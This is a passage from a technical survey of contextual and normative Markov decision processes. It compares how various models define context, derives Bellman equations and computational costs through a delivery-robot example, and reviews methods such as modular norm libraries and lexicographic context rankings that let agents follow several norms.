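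The order of events also differs from that in Guo and colleagues' model. The agent acts, then the context occurs, and the reward depends on that context. When the agent acts, it knows all the earlier contexts but not the one that will determine its reward. A delivery robot faces this situation if somebody can enter the bathroom between the robot's decision and its arrival.

Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025) in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* compute the context from the state with a function $\mathcal{Z}: S\to C$. For example, a car's position might determine whether it is in a town, on a highway or in a construction zone. Each context has its own reward functions and its own lexicographic order, a strict ranking in which a lower objective only breaks ties in the higher ones. The car puts travel time first on the highway and pedestrians'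 safety first in a busy town. If a stretch of road belongs to two contexts, a ranking of the contexts determines which one applies. The algorithm computes a policy for each context and then merges the policies.

Rustagi and colleagues describe the features that determine the context as exogenous, meaning they change independently of the agent's actions. The car cannot move a construction zone, but it can drive around one, so it has some control over which context it is in. Because $\mathcal{Z}$ depends only on the state, the state must contain every circumstance that matters. To use this model for the bathroom norm, a designer would have to include occupancy in the state.

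### The definitions compared

| Model | Is the context observed? | When can it change? | Can the agent affect it? | What does it alter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balkenius and Winberg | Yes, except in card sorting | Between trials or phases of an experiment | No, except in card sorting | Reward, in the experiments |
| Hallak and colleagues | No | Between episodes | No | Both by definition; only dynamics in the analysis |
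| Modi and colleagues | Yes, before the episode | Between episodes | No | Both |
| Guo and colleagues | Yes, at every step | At every step | No | Reward |
| Ren and colleagues | No | At any step, as a Markov chain | No, in the case they solve | Both by definition; only dynamics in the case they solve |
| Tennenholtz and colleagues | Yes, but only after acting | At every step | Yes | Both |
| Rustagi and colleagues | Yes, through the state | When the state changes | Yes, by moving elsewhere | Reward and the order of objectives |

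Guo and colleagues' model fits the bathroom example best, because the robot can see the occupant, and the occupant comes and goes during the task without changing how the robot moves. It fits the roadblock example less well, because a closed road also changes the transition function.

### Context as everything the agent observes

"Context" means something different in a *contextual decision process* than in a contextual MDP. Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, use the word for all the information on which the agent bases its action. In an ordinary MDP, the context is the state and the number of steps taken. For an agent that cannot see the whole state, it may be the entire history of observations, actions and rewards. For a program that plays Atari games, it can be the last four frames.

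This meaning also comes from contextual bandits, where the context is what the learner sees before it chooses. Hallak and colleagues kept the idea of context as background information that distinguishes one problem from another, while Jiang and colleagues kept the idea of context as an input to the decision. Jiang and colleagues wanted a single framework for studying how agents can learn from rich observations such as images, and that purpose does not require separating the parts of an image that concern the task from those that concern a norm.

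For the delivery robot, the context in this sense would be its position and the bathroom's occupancy, or a camera image showing both. No separate variable would indicate when the norm was active. Results about contextual decision processes therefore do not automatically apply to models of norms, even though both use the word "context".

### Two Bellman equations

If the context stays fixed, it is only a label on the ordinary Bellman equation:

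$$Q^*_c(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T^c(s,a,s')\Big[R^c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*_c(s',a')\Big]$$

The same $c$ appears on both sides of each equation, so the agent can solve the equations separately for each context. For example, the values for an occupied bathroom don't affect those for a free one.

If the context can change at each step, the agent has to average over the next context as well as the next state. Let $P(c'|c)$ be the probability that context $c'$ follows context $c$. When the agent cannot influence the context and the context does not alter the dynamics, the equation is

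$$Q^*(s,c,a)=R(s,a,c)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\sum_{c'}T(s,a,s')\,P(c'|c)\max_{a'}Q^*(s',c',a')$$

The values for different contexts now depend on one another. Tennenholtz and colleagues cover the more general case in which the latest state and action also affect the next context. They solve it by treating state and context as one larger state.

The two equations can lead to different decisions. Suppose the delivery robot can also wait at the fork, with a reward of −1 per step. At each step, an occupant leaves the bathroom with probability 1/2, and somebody enters an empty bathroom with probability 1/8, so the bathroom is occupied 20% of the time. The sanction depends on whether the bathroom is occupied when the robot sets off.

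With the fixed-context equation, an occupied bathroom stays occupied for ever. Waiting for a step and then taking the hall is worth −1 − 5 = −6, so the robot takes the hall at once, for −5. With the equation for changing contexts, the robot can wait until the occupant leaves. If $V$ is the value of doing so,

$$V=-1+\tfrac12(-2)+\tfrac12V$$

which gives $V = -4$. The robot therefore waits, and its average reward rises from −2.6 to 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−4) = −2.4.

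Guo and colleagues' agent falls between these two. It observes the context at every step, but it calculates the Q-values for each norm as if that norm's reward function would stay in force. In this example it would take the hall, a detour that still respects the norm but loses one more point on average than waiting would.

The shortcut matters more when a norm is about to come into force. For example, a robot may have a noisy job and a quiet job left to do at 9:30 p.m., with quiet hours starting at 10 p.m. If it plans as though the present rules will last, it has no reason to do the noisy job first. At 10 p.m. it may have to choose between breaking the norm and leaving the noisy job undone. An agent that uses $P(c'|c)$ can anticipate the change, provided the time is part of the context.

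So the fixed-context equation suits a norm that depends on the country or the agent's role, and the equation for changing contexts suits one that can start to apply during a task. But the second equation needs a reasonable estimate of $P(c'|c)$. If occupants actually left with probability 1/10 per step and the robot kept assuming 1/2, it would wait ten steps and score −12 on average. It would also score −12 by walking in immediately and taking the sanction.

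## Is the result more than an ordinary MDP with a larger state?

If the agent can see the context, the result is just an ordinary MDP with a larger state, because a designer can always treat each pair of state and context as one state without changing the optimal policies. The delivery robot has seven positions and two contexts, so its larger MDP has 14 states, such as (fork, occupied) and (fork, free). Keeping state and context apart is worthwhile only if it makes the problem quicker to solve, easier to learn or easier to extend to new contexts.

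### The equivalence

Call the pair $x=(s,c)$ the augmented state. Suppose that the agent sees the context before it acts, and that the context is Markovian, which means that the next context depends on the present one but not on earlier ones. The augmented state then has these transition and reward functions:

$$T'(x,a,x')=T(s,a,s')\,P(c'|c),\qquad R'(x,a)=R(s,a,c)$$

With each pair of state and context treated as a single state, the result is an ordinary MDP. For any pair $x$ and action $a$, the probabilities of the next pairs sum to 1 because the probabilities of the next states and those of the next contexts each sum to 1. Given $x$ and $a$, neither the next pair nor the reward depends on anything that happened before $x$.

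The two models also have the same policies, because a rule $\pi(a|s,c)$ that gives a probability to each action for every state and context is also a rule $\pi(a|x)$ for every pair $x$. Under a given policy, the probability of any sequence of states, contexts and actions is a product of factors from $\pi$, $T$ and $P$, which are identical in both models. Every sequence therefore has the same probability and earns the same rewards in both. Every policy then has the same expected return in both, so a policy that is optimal in one is optimal in the other.

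The proof also works if the context changes the transition function, or if the agent's actions affect the context, because $T'$ can include those effects. Pla, Richard and colleagues (2026) start from this form in *Minimax PAC Bounds for Learning in Exogenous Contextual MDPs*. Their agent observes an augmented state, and they write the Bellman equation over pairs.

If the context is not Markovian, the designer has to enlarge it, as with the can-collecting robot's battery. For example, if every visitor stays in the bathroom for exactly three steps, the context must include the time since the visitor arrived.

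Wan, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that any MDP with finitely many states, actions and reward values can be rewritten so that all its randomness comes from an exogenous context, which the agent cannot influence, and everything else follows deterministically. For example, a robot that slips on one step in ten is equivalent to a robot that never moves at random, plus a ten-sided die, rolled out of its sight, that determines whether it slips. Such a description exists for every MDP of this kind, but it is not always useful.

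### When the context is hidden

If the agent cannot see the context, the pairs $(s,c)$ still form an MDP, but the agent observes only $s$. The problem is then a partially observable MDP (POMDP), and the agent generally needs to remember its past observations or keep a probability for each possible context.

Memory can sometimes make up for missing context. In an example from Biedenkapp, the action and the context are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An agent that can't observe the context earns 1/2 on average if both contexts are equally common. But if the context stays fixed, an agent with memory can infer it from the first reward and choose correctly from then on.

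A problem with a fixed hidden context is an especially simple kind of POMDP. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013) describes tasks that differ in a physical parameter the agent can't observe. Each task is an ordinary MDP once the parameter is known, and the parameter doesn't change during a task, so the agent only has to estimate a constant. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) lets the parameter change within an episode in response to what the agent and its partner do, so the agent has to track those changes. If the parameter were known and constant, this problem would also be an ordinary MDP.

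Keeping the context as a separate variable therefore adds no expressive power to an MDP or a POMDP.

### How much computation does it save?

Guo and colleagues accept that adding the context to the state could make an agent comply with norms, but they object that the state space would become too large. A program can solve an MDP by starting with rough Q-values and applying the Bellman equation repeatedly until they converge. Each sweep updates every combination of state and action, and each update sums over every possible next state. With the augmented state, a sweep takes about $(|S||C|)^2|A|$ operations, where $|S|$, $|C|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of original states, contexts and actions.

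Guo and colleagues instead solve one MDP for each reward function and use the context only to choose between the solutions. With $|N|$ reward functions, a sweep through all the MDPs takes about $|N||S|^2|A|$ operations.

Their cocktail party shows how far apart these formulas are. The room is a grid of 15 by 15 squares, so there are 225 states. Five guests, each of whom either wants something or doesn't, make $2^5=32$ contexts. There are six reward functions, one for the task and one for each guest. If the agent can move in four directions or stay put, it has five actions. The augmented MDP then takes 259.2 million operations per sweep, compared with 1.52 million for the separate MDPs, a ratio of about 171. (Guo and colleagues give only the formulas. These figures and the other counts below are arithmetic, not measurements.)

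This comparison makes the augmented MDP look worse than it is. The figure of 259.2 million assumes that the program treats the augmented state as an undivided whole, as if it knew nothing about how states and contexts change. But Guo and colleagues assume that the context changes independently of the agent, and the program can use this assumption too. It can average over the next context first, and then over the next state:

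$$W(s',c)=\sum_{c'}P(c'|c)\max_{a'}Q^*(s',c',a')$$

$$Q^*(s,c,a)=R(s,a,c)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,W(s',c)$$

The first line takes about $|S||C|^2$ operations, or 0.23 million, and the second takes about $|S|^2|C||A|$, or 8.1 million. The total is about 8.3 million, and the answer is exactly the same as before.

The cost falls further if the environment draws a new context at each step without regard to the last one. Pla and colleagues show that the program then needs only one value per state, averaged over the contexts that might occur. If $\mu(c)$ is the probability of context $c$, and the context does not affect how the agent moves, their equation becomes

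$$\bar V(s)=\sum_c\mu(c)\max_a\Big[R(s,a,c)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\bar V(s')\Big]$$

The inner sum does not depend on the context, so the program computes it once for all 32 contexts. This takes $|S|^2|A|$ operations, and combining the results with the rewards takes another $|S||C||A|$, for a total of about 0.29 million.

| Method | Are the values exact? | Operations per sweep |
|---|---|---|
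| Augmented MDP, ignoring the independence of the context | Yes | 259.2 million |
| Augmented MDP, using the independence | Yes | 8.3 million |
| Augmented MDP, with a new context drawn at each step | Yes, if contexts do change this way | 0.29 million |
| One MDP per reward function (Guo and colleagues) | No, if the context changes | 1.52 million |

Taken literally, Guo and colleagues' formula for the probability of a demonstration describes the case in the third row, where exact planning takes less computation than their method.

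These counts are rough because they allow for a move from any square to any other. If each move leads to one known square and the program skips impossible moves, the four figures drop to about 1.15 million, 266,000, 37,000 and 6,750, in the order of the table. The method of Guo and colleagues then has the lowest count, but its advantage over exact planning is a factor of between 5 and 40, rather than 171.

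Their method's computational advantage over exact planning also grows with the number of guests. Twenty guests make over a million contexts but only 21 reward functions. By the original formulas, a sweep of the separate MDPs takes 5.3 million operations. Exact planning takes about 1.2 billion even if a new context is drawn at each step, and more than 200 trillion if contexts persist. A designer could reasonably choose either approach with five guests, but exact planning for twenty needs further simplification.

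Sampling is one such simplification. Pla and colleagues prove that when the environment draws a new context at each step, a program can estimate $\bar V$ from a sample of contexts, and the number it needs does not depend on how many contexts exist. If the agent knows the rewards and the transition function, the number grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, for rewards between 0 and 1, the expression comes to 100,000. That is a lot of samples for five guests, but it is the same for twenty.

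Once the agent has these averaged values, it can observe the current context and then work out the best action. One example from Pla and colleagues is Tetris, where the state is the board and the context is the incoming piece. The player needs one value for each board, averaged over the pieces that might come next, rather than a separate value for each combination of board and piece.

Guo and colleagues also compared their method's running time with that of three older IRL algorithms, on the cocktail party and on a scenario in which a car brings supplies to a marathon runner. The time per iteration grew exponentially with the number of guests or supply points for the older algorithms, and linearly for theirs. One of the older algorithms, Bayesian IRL, was still faster at the sizes they tested, but they expect their method to catch up on larger problems. They report no times for a program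 that uses the independence of the context to plan exactly, which would have been a more demanding comparison.

### The price of not looking ahead

Guo and colleagues' method saves time partly by leaving out the context's transitions. When the robot could wait at the fork, it lost one point on average because of this shortcut. The loss can be larger, and the shortcut can also lead the robot to break the norm.

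Suppose that the delivery robot breaks the norm if somebody is in the bathroom when it arrives, not when it sets off. Somebody is inside now, but will leave in time with probability 0.9. The bathroom route is then worth

$$-2-0.1\times10=-3$$

If a robot treats the present context as permanent, it values the route at −12, so it takes the hall for −5 and loses 2 points on average.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If the bathroom is free now, but somebody will enter before the robot arrives with probability 0.5, the bathroom route is worth

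$$-2-0.5\times10=-7$$

The robot values this option at −2 and chooses it over the hall, which is worth −5. It loses 2 points again, but now it also walks in on somebody half the time.

More generally, if $q$ is the probability that the bathroom is occupied on arrival, the bathroom is the better choice when $-2-10q>-5$, which means $q<0.3$. A robot that treats an occupied room as permanently occupied loses $3-10q$ in expected reward when $q$ is below 0.3. This loss is at most 3, the length of the detour, because the error only makes the robot slower. A robot that treats a free room as permanently free loses $10q-3$ when $q$ is above 0.3. This loss can reach 7 because the error makes the robot break the norm.

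The shortcut does no harm if contexts change slowly enough. For example, if an occupant leaves with probability 1/2 before the robot arrives, and somebody enters a free room with probability 1/8, then $q$ is 0.5 when the room starts occupied and 0.125 when it starts free. A robot that has to commit to a route immediately chooses correctly in both cases, even though it values both routes through the bathroom incorrectly.

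A designer can also include only some of the context in the plan. The clock is easy to predict, so it is an obvious candidate. The mood of each guest at a party is harder to predict, so the agent could observe it without including it in the plan. According to Pla and colleagues, Chitnis and Lozano-Pérez (2019) automate this choice by selecting a subset of the exogenous variables that reduces the computation needed for planning without making the decisions worse.

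### Learning with a separate context

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities has to estimate them from experience. If it treats the augmented state as a whole, it must learn separately what happens after each action in each combination of state and context. But if its actions don't affect the context, it can learn how contexts change just by watching.

*Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) measures how much this helps. Its model is explicitly an ordinary MDP whose state has two parts, one that the agent can control and an exogenous one that it cannot. The paper assumes that the agent already knows how the controllable part works, so it only has to learn the exogenous part. The agent doesn't need to try out actions to explore, because it sees how the exogenous part changes no matter which actions it takes.

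They compare algorithms by their regret, the total reward a learner loses compared with an agent that follows the best policy from the start. For a standard algorithm that plans with estimated transition probabilities, the main term in the upper bound on regret after $K$ episodes is proportional to $\sqrt{|S||C||A|K}$, where $S$ is the controllable part and $C$ the exogenous part. For their version, it is proportional to $\sqrt{|C|K}$. With the numbers from the cocktail party, the term shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{225\times5}$, or about 34. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on $\sqrt{|C|K}$. Separating the context from the state thus removes the need to learn about every combination, but a large context space still leads to high regret.

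In one experiment, a taxi carried passengers across a 5-by-5 grid. Traffic blocked three locations at random, and the taxi saw at each step which ones were blocked. Over ten repetitions, the new algorithm learned the best policy within the first few episodes, while the standard one needed thousands to do about as well. In another experiment, an agent sold shares at a price it could not influence, with 101 possible holdings and 1,000 possible prices. Q-learning that used the separation reached a good policy within roughly 10 to 100 episodes, while ordinary Q-learning improved slowly.

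This test of the separation isn't quite fair, because the new algorithms were also given the rules for how the taxi moves and how a sale changes the holding. The standard algorithms had to learn these rules, and some of the improvement must come from that difference. Maran and colleagues acknowledge that assuming these rules are known is a limitation, as is their restriction to problems small enough for a table of values. They also assume the rewards are known. A robot that has to learn which norms apply, and how serious it is to break them, doesn't know its rewards and can't learn them from observing how contexts change.

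Observing the context also helps the agent. Wan and colleagues find that the best achievable regret grows with $r\sqrt{K}$ when the exogenous variable is hidden, and with $\sqrt{rK}$ when the agent observes it. Here $r$ counts the independent ways the variable can affect transitions and rewards, and is at most the number of values the variable can take. If $r$ were 32, observing the variable would reduce the bound by a factor of between 5 and 6.

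### Contexts that the agent has never met

A table of Q-values for augmented states has no entries for contexts absent from training. If context is a separate variable, a designer can specify how contexts relate to one another, and the agent can use that relationship in a new context. Recent studies suggest that this can work well, but they mostly vary physical parameters such as gravity, mass and friction rather than norms.

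*Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* starts from a single training context, $c_0$. It assumes that rewards and transitions change smoothly as the context changes, and that the agent knows how fast they change near $c_0$. When the transitions are deterministic, with $f^{c}(s,a)$ as the next state in context $c$, the agent can estimate what the same action would have done elsewhere:

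$$f^{c}(s,a)\approx f^{c_0}(s,a)+\partial_c f^{c_0}(s,a)\,(c-c_0)$$

It estimates the reward in the same way. The context-enhanced Bellman equation is the Bellman equation with these estimates in place of the true rewards and transitions. The agent can use its real experience of $c_0$ to generate artificial experience of nearby contexts, then train on the artificial experience. Under the smoothness assumptions, the error in the Q-values for a given policy grows at most with the square of the distance from $c_0$.

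The paper confirmed this rate by exact calculation in a small grid world where the context was the probability of slipping. It then trained ten policies with each of three methods on simulated control tasks and averaged their returns over 64 runs. The first method used only the original context, the second added artificial experience, and the third added real experience of nearby contexts as an idealised benchmark. Artificial experience usually did about as well as real experience, and both usually beat training on the original context alone. There were exceptions, such as when a simulated cheetah had to run faster than 2.6 (in the simulator's units) and training on only the original context worked best.

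Some of these contexts changed the reward and not the physics, such as the cheetah's target speed or a simulated ant's target direction. These are closer to norms because they alter what the agent ought to do. But they change gradually, whereas quiet hours begin abruptly at 10 p.m. An agent that extrapolated from 9 p.m. would conclude that drilling is equally acceptable at 11 p.m. Extrapolation also doesn't apply to "occupied" and "free", which have no values between them.

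*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) studies contexts that switch abruptly. In most of its tasks, the context can reverse the effect of the agent's actions or swap its controls. In the paper's method, DMA\*-SH, one network infers the context from a short record of recent moves and summarises it in eight numbers. A second network, called a hypernetwork, turns these numbers into some of the policy's weights. A third network uses the same weights to predict the next state, and only its prediction errors train the first two networks.

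The study covered 14 simulated tasks. For each task, the agent trained on 20 contexts and then faced 20 new ones from within the training range and 20 from outside it. The researchers repeated this ten times. The table shows scores averaged over all three sets of contexts and scaled to make tasks comparable. Contexts "overlap" if one context-blind policy can do well in all of them.

| Method | Context | How the policy uses it | Overlapping contexts | Non-overlapping contexts |
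|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Ignored | Not at all | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Concat | Known | Added to the state | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Decision Adapter | Known | Through hypernetworks | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DMA | Inferred | Added to the state | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| DMA\*-SH | Inferred | Through a shared hypernetwork | 0.76 | 0.80 |

When contexts overlap, an agent that adds the known context to its state does no better than one that ignores it, but ignoring the context lowers the score by almost half when there is no overlap. The bathroom norm is a case without overlap, because no single route is best both when the room is free and when it is occupied.

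More surprisingly, DMA\*-SH, which infers the context, scored 11.5% higher on average than Concat and 4.6% higher than Decision Adapter on the new contexts alone, although both of those methods receive the true context. Inferring the context cannot give an agent more information about it than receiving it does, so the advantage presumably comes from how the networks are built and trained. Results from the two methods that add the context to the state support this reading. These methods differ mainly in whether the context is known or inferred, and their overall scores are 0.73 and 0.72, with overlapping margins of error. In these tasks, then, the agent loses little by having to infer the context, and how the context enters the policy matters more. This is consistent with the equivalence proof, which shows that the optimal policies are the same, but not that a network will find them equally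 easily from every description of the problem.

The result may not carry over to norms. Benad and colleagues keep the reward the same in every context and warn that their method may be less effective when context changes the reward. Their agent also infers the context from how it moves, so, like Ren and colleagues' agent, it could not tell whether an unseen person was in the bathroom.

Biedenkapp observes that research on contextual reinforcement learning has generally concentrated on physical quantities, and he lists legal and ethical contexts among the open problems. He argues that agents should condition their behaviour explicitly on such contexts, and that shaping rewards indirectly through human feedback is not enough. A comparable test for norms would have to vary who is present, the agent's role and the local rules, then measure how often the agent breaks a norm in combinations it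 did not encounter in training.

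## How does an agent choose when several norms may apply?

So far, the delivery robot has had only one norm to follow. A hospital robot might have twenty, covering privacy, noise, hygiene and who goes first through a door. Several may apply at once, and they may contradict each other. The robot has to work out which norms apply, decide what to do if it cannot follow them all, and still finish its job.

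### Planning with every norm at once

Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues (2012) introduced the Normative MDP so that agents could estimate the risk of violating an electronic contract before signing it. *Norm Monitoring with Asymmetric Information* (Meneguzzi, Logan and Fagundes, 2014) writes the model as $(S,A,T,R,N,D)$, where $N$ is the set of norms and $D(n)$ is the probability that the authority detects a violation of norm $n$. A sanction can change the agent's state as well as its reward. *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement* (Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi) simulates agents on one-way lanes, where the authority fines an agent it catches going the wrong way and turns it round.

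*Design and evaluation of norm-aware agents based on Normative Markov Decision Processes* (Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues, 2016) uses the model to measure how much reward an agent loses by following norms. It compares a norm-compliant agent with a self-interested one, which breaks a norm when it expects to gain by doing so. Suppose the delivery robot receives its sanction of 10 only if somebody reports it, which happens with probability $d$. When the bathroom is occupied, the shortcut is worth $-2-10d$, so a self-interested robot takes it whenever $d$ is below 0.3. At $d=0.2$, this robot takes the shortcut even when the bathroom is occupied and averages −2.4 per trip. A norm-compliant robot still averages −2.6, so it loses 0.2 per trip by complying.

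An agent can also obey some norms unconditionally and weigh the consequences of breaking others. In the 2010 forerunner of the model, Fagundes and colleagues let the agent choose which norms it will consider breaking. It removes the actions prohibited by the other norms from its options. For each norm it might break, it makes a copy of the MDP in which the consequences of being caught apply, such as the loss of certain actions. If the agent takes a prohibited action, it moves into that copy with the probability of detection and otherwise stays in the original.

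The agent may not know how closely the authority is watching. Meneguzzi and colleagues had eleven agents learn whether to stop in a no-parking zone under different levels of enforcement, from none to certain detection. The agents then moved to a world where the authority detected half of all violations. Those used to laxer enforcement received more sanctions than they expected, so they could tell that their policy was wrong. Agents used to stricter enforcement had no such evidence, because an agent that obeys a norm never finds out how often violations go unpunished. An authority could therefore save money by enforcing a norm strictly when an agent arrives and relaxing enforcement later.

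Normative MDPs become so large because each yes-or-no fact in the state doubles the number of states, so $n$ such facts multiply it by $2^n$. In a related parking problem from *Reinforcement Learning of Normative Monitoring Intensities* (Li, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016), the agent drives across a grid of 25 cells and can collect the reward for parking only once. The state must therefore include whether the agent has already parked, which makes 50 states. If the delivery robot had 20 norms, each with its own yes-or-no condition, its seven positions would become about 7.3 million states.

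Some norms don't enlarge the state space. A speed limit on a particular road depends on where the car is and how fast it is going, so if the state already includes both, the norm only changes the reward. Krishnamoorthy points out that the 2016 model takes its norms as fixed at design time. The sanctions for every state can therefore be computed before the agent starts, and the state doesn't need to include the norms themselves. The exponential growth comes from norms whose conditions refer to extra facts, such as who is in which room. Changing a norm also takes a lot of computation, because the designer has to solve the whole model again.

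### One small MDP for each set of active norms

Krishnamoorthy and colleagues rely on the fact that most norms apply only in a few places, so only a few can be active together. Their Modular Normative MDP is a library of small MDPs, which the designer prepares before the robot starts work:

1. Solve an MDP with the task reward $R_0$ alone.
2. Find every set of norms that can be active together, by checking whether there are any states in which all of them apply.
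3. If norms in a set contradict each other, keep the one with the highest priority and drop the others.
4. Add the sanctions of the remaining norms to the task reward. For set $i$, with $B_i$ as the total of these sanctions (a negative number, or zero if the move breaks no norm), the reward is $R_i(s,a,s')=R_0(s,a,s')+B_i(s,a,s')$.
5. Solve the MDP with this reward and store its policy.

At run time the robot identifies the active norms, looks up the policy for that set and takes the action it recommends. If the active set changes, the robot switches to another policy. It also checks the most promising next states, so that it can switch one step before a norm comes into force. (Guo and colleagues later replaced the lookup with an activation function that the agent learns from demonstrations.)

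With 20 norms of which at most two can overlap, the library needs one MDP for the task, one for each norm and at most one for each pair:

$$1+20+\frac{20\times19}{2}=211$$

There are $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ possible sets of 20 norms, and the method leaves out nearly all of them. It leaves out fewer when more norms can be active together. The limit rises to 1,351 sets if up to three norms can be active at once, and to 21,700 if up to five can. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues concede that if all the norms interact, they need the full model again.

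The pseudocode checks every possible set of norms, which means over a million checks for 20 norms. A programmer can skip most of these, because if two norms never apply in the same place, no larger set that includes both needs to be checked.

The library is also easier to update. To add a 21st norm that overlaps with at most one other at a time, the designer solves up to 21 new MDPs and leaves the existing 211 alone.

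The robot still has to find out which norms are active, and checking every condition of every norm could be slow. Krishnamoorthy arranges the conditions in a tree of questions, with the most informative ones near the top. In one example, the robot first checks whether the hallway is on fire, then whether its owner is there, and then whether the owner is approaching the fire. If so, it protects the owner, and if not, it puts out the fire. At each question, the robot has a provisional set of norms based on the answers so far, so it can stop early and deal with the fire if it has no time to look for its owner or cannot see well enough.

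Krishnamoorthy and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated road network with four parallel highways, H1 to H4. The state was the car's location and direction, and the car received a task reward only at the destination. Under norms about direction and speed, the car drove fast until it reached H3, where it slowed to the speed limit. They then declared a hospital emergency, in which a permission to drive fast and ignore a stop sign took priority over the ordinary rules. The car then drove to its destination as fast as it could.

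In a run with only the direction norms, the car headed towards H2, where the norm went against its direction of travel, and had to loop back to H3. The policy it followed on H3 did not account for the norm on H2, which was not yet active, and one step's notice was not enough to prevent the detour.

The researchers also ran 50 trials on randomly generated problems with random norms, to avoid relying on a few hand-picked cases. They solved each problem with value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly, and with trust region policy optimisation, which adjusts the policy directly. With both algorithms, the modular method's computing time grew roughly with the square of the number of norms when at most two norms could interact, and with the cube when at most three could. The full model's time grew exponentially, and the researchers could not solve it for more than 20 norms on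 a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory.

All the policies earned less as the number of norms increased, partly because the agents had to take longer routes. The policy that ignored norms did much worse than the other two because it accumulated penalties. The modular policy earned somewhat less than the full one. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues suggest this may be because the agent sometimes went in loops. Detours like the one to H2 would also make it earn less.

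Random norms allow a fair comparison of computing times, but they don't indicate how often real norms overlap. In a hospital corridor at night, norms about quiet, privacy, hygiene and giving way to trolleys might all apply at once. If ten norms can be active there, the corridor could need 1,024 MDPs, one for each combination of active norms.

### Policies that go round in circles

The car that turned back from H2 at least reached its destination. An agent that switches between separately computed policies can also get stuck.

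Suppose that a robot can reach its destination in 2 steps through either a west door or an east door, and the doors are one step apart. A hall offers a third route, which takes 5 steps from either door. People are getting changed behind both doors. One norm prohibits the robot from using the west door, but it is active only when the robot is standing there, and a second norm does the same for the east door. Each violation subtracts 10 and each step subtracts 1. The options are the same at both doors:

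| Option | Value with only this door's norm | Value with both norms |
|---|---|---|
| Use this door | −12 | −12 |
| Walk to the other door and use it | −3 | −13 |
| Take the hall | −5 | −5 |

At the west door, the robot follows the policy for the west norm and walks to the east door. There, the east norm becomes active and the west norm lapses, so the robot switches to a new policy and walks back. Although each policy is correct for the norm it includes, the robot walks back and forth forever, losing a point each time, when it could take the hall and break no norm.

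Krishnamoorthy and colleagues have the robot watch for a repeated state-action pair. When it finds one, it switches to a joint policy, which is the policy for an MDP that includes all the norms involved in the loop. The last column of the table shows this policy for the example, where the robot takes the hall. They argue that the robot cannot repeat the loop, because the joint policy is optimal for the whole sequence of states.

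The procedure for building the library leaves out the MDP that the robot needs here, because the two door norms never apply in the same state. Either the designer adds this MDP in advance or the robot has to solve it when the situation arises. The limit of 211 MDPs allows for every pair of norms, but a loop with three norms would need another MDP.

The robot must also keep following the joint policy after it leaves the doors. One step into the hall, neither norm is active. If the robot then returned to the policy for the task alone, it would turn round, because the route back through a door takes 3 steps and the route ahead takes 4.

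### A ranking for each context

Rustagi and colleagues look for such loops before the robot sets off. Their Contextual Lexicographic MDP also avoids adding penalties to the task reward. A function $\mathcal Z$ assigns every state to a context, and each context has its own lexicographic order of objectives. One of the objectives must be to reach a goal. When a state could belong to more than one context, a ranking of contexts, $\Omega$, determines which one applies.

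One of their test problems is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse. The contexts appear here from the highest to the lowest in $\Omega$:

| Context | First objective | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution zone, with slippery tiles | Avoid damage from slipping | Deliver quickly | Avoid inconveniencing workers |
| Normal operation | Deliver quickly | Avoid damage from slipping | Avoid inconveniencing workers |
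| Worker zone, in narrow corridors | Avoid inconveniencing workers | Deliver quickly | Avoid damage from slipping |

For each context, the planner computes a policy as if that context applied everywhere. It then merges the policies, so that in each state the robot takes the action from the policy for that state's context. On slippery tiles in the warehouse, the merged policy follows the first row of the table, and in narrow corridors it follows the third.

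The merged policy can contain the same kind of loop as before, so the planner checks whether the robot can still reach the goal. It sets aside the real rewards and gives the goal a reward of 1 and every other state 0. If $\pi_G$ is the merged policy and $R_e$ this artificial reward, the value of a state is

$$V_r(s)=R_e(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,\pi_G(s),s')\,V_r(s')$$

All values start at 0, and the planner applies the equation until they stop changing. Any state from which the robot can reach the goal ends up with a positive value. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state five steps from the goal has a value of $0.9^5$, or about 0.59, if every step is certain to succeed. The values of the two doors depend only on each other, so they stay at 0. Rustagi and colleagues call this a conflict, but Krishnamoorthy and colleagues use that word for norms that contradict each other.

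The repair starts from the least important context involved:

1. Among the states with a value of 0, find the context that ranks lowest in $\Omega$.
2. Free the actions in that context and in any context below it. Hold the actions in all higher contexts fixed.
3. Compute new policies for the freed contexts, from the highest to the lowest, and fix each one before moving on to the next.
4. Check again whether the robot can reach the goal from every state. If not, free the next higher context as well and repeat.

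Suppose the west door belongs to a higher-ranked context than the east door. The planner keeps the instruction to walk from west to east and looks for a new policy at the east door. Going back west would only return the robot to the east door, so the planner chooses the hall there. A robot that starts in the west therefore walks one step east and then takes the hall, which takes 6 steps in total. A joint plan for both norms would have taken 5, but the planner keeps the higher-ranked context's instruction even though it has become pointless.

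Rustagi and colleagues prove that the repair works, assuming some policy consistent with $\Omega$ can reach the goal from every state. That assumption may fail in a context where another objective ranks above reaching the goal. For example, if every way out of a coral reef damages the coral, and avoiding that damage is the robot's top objective there, its best policy is to never leave.

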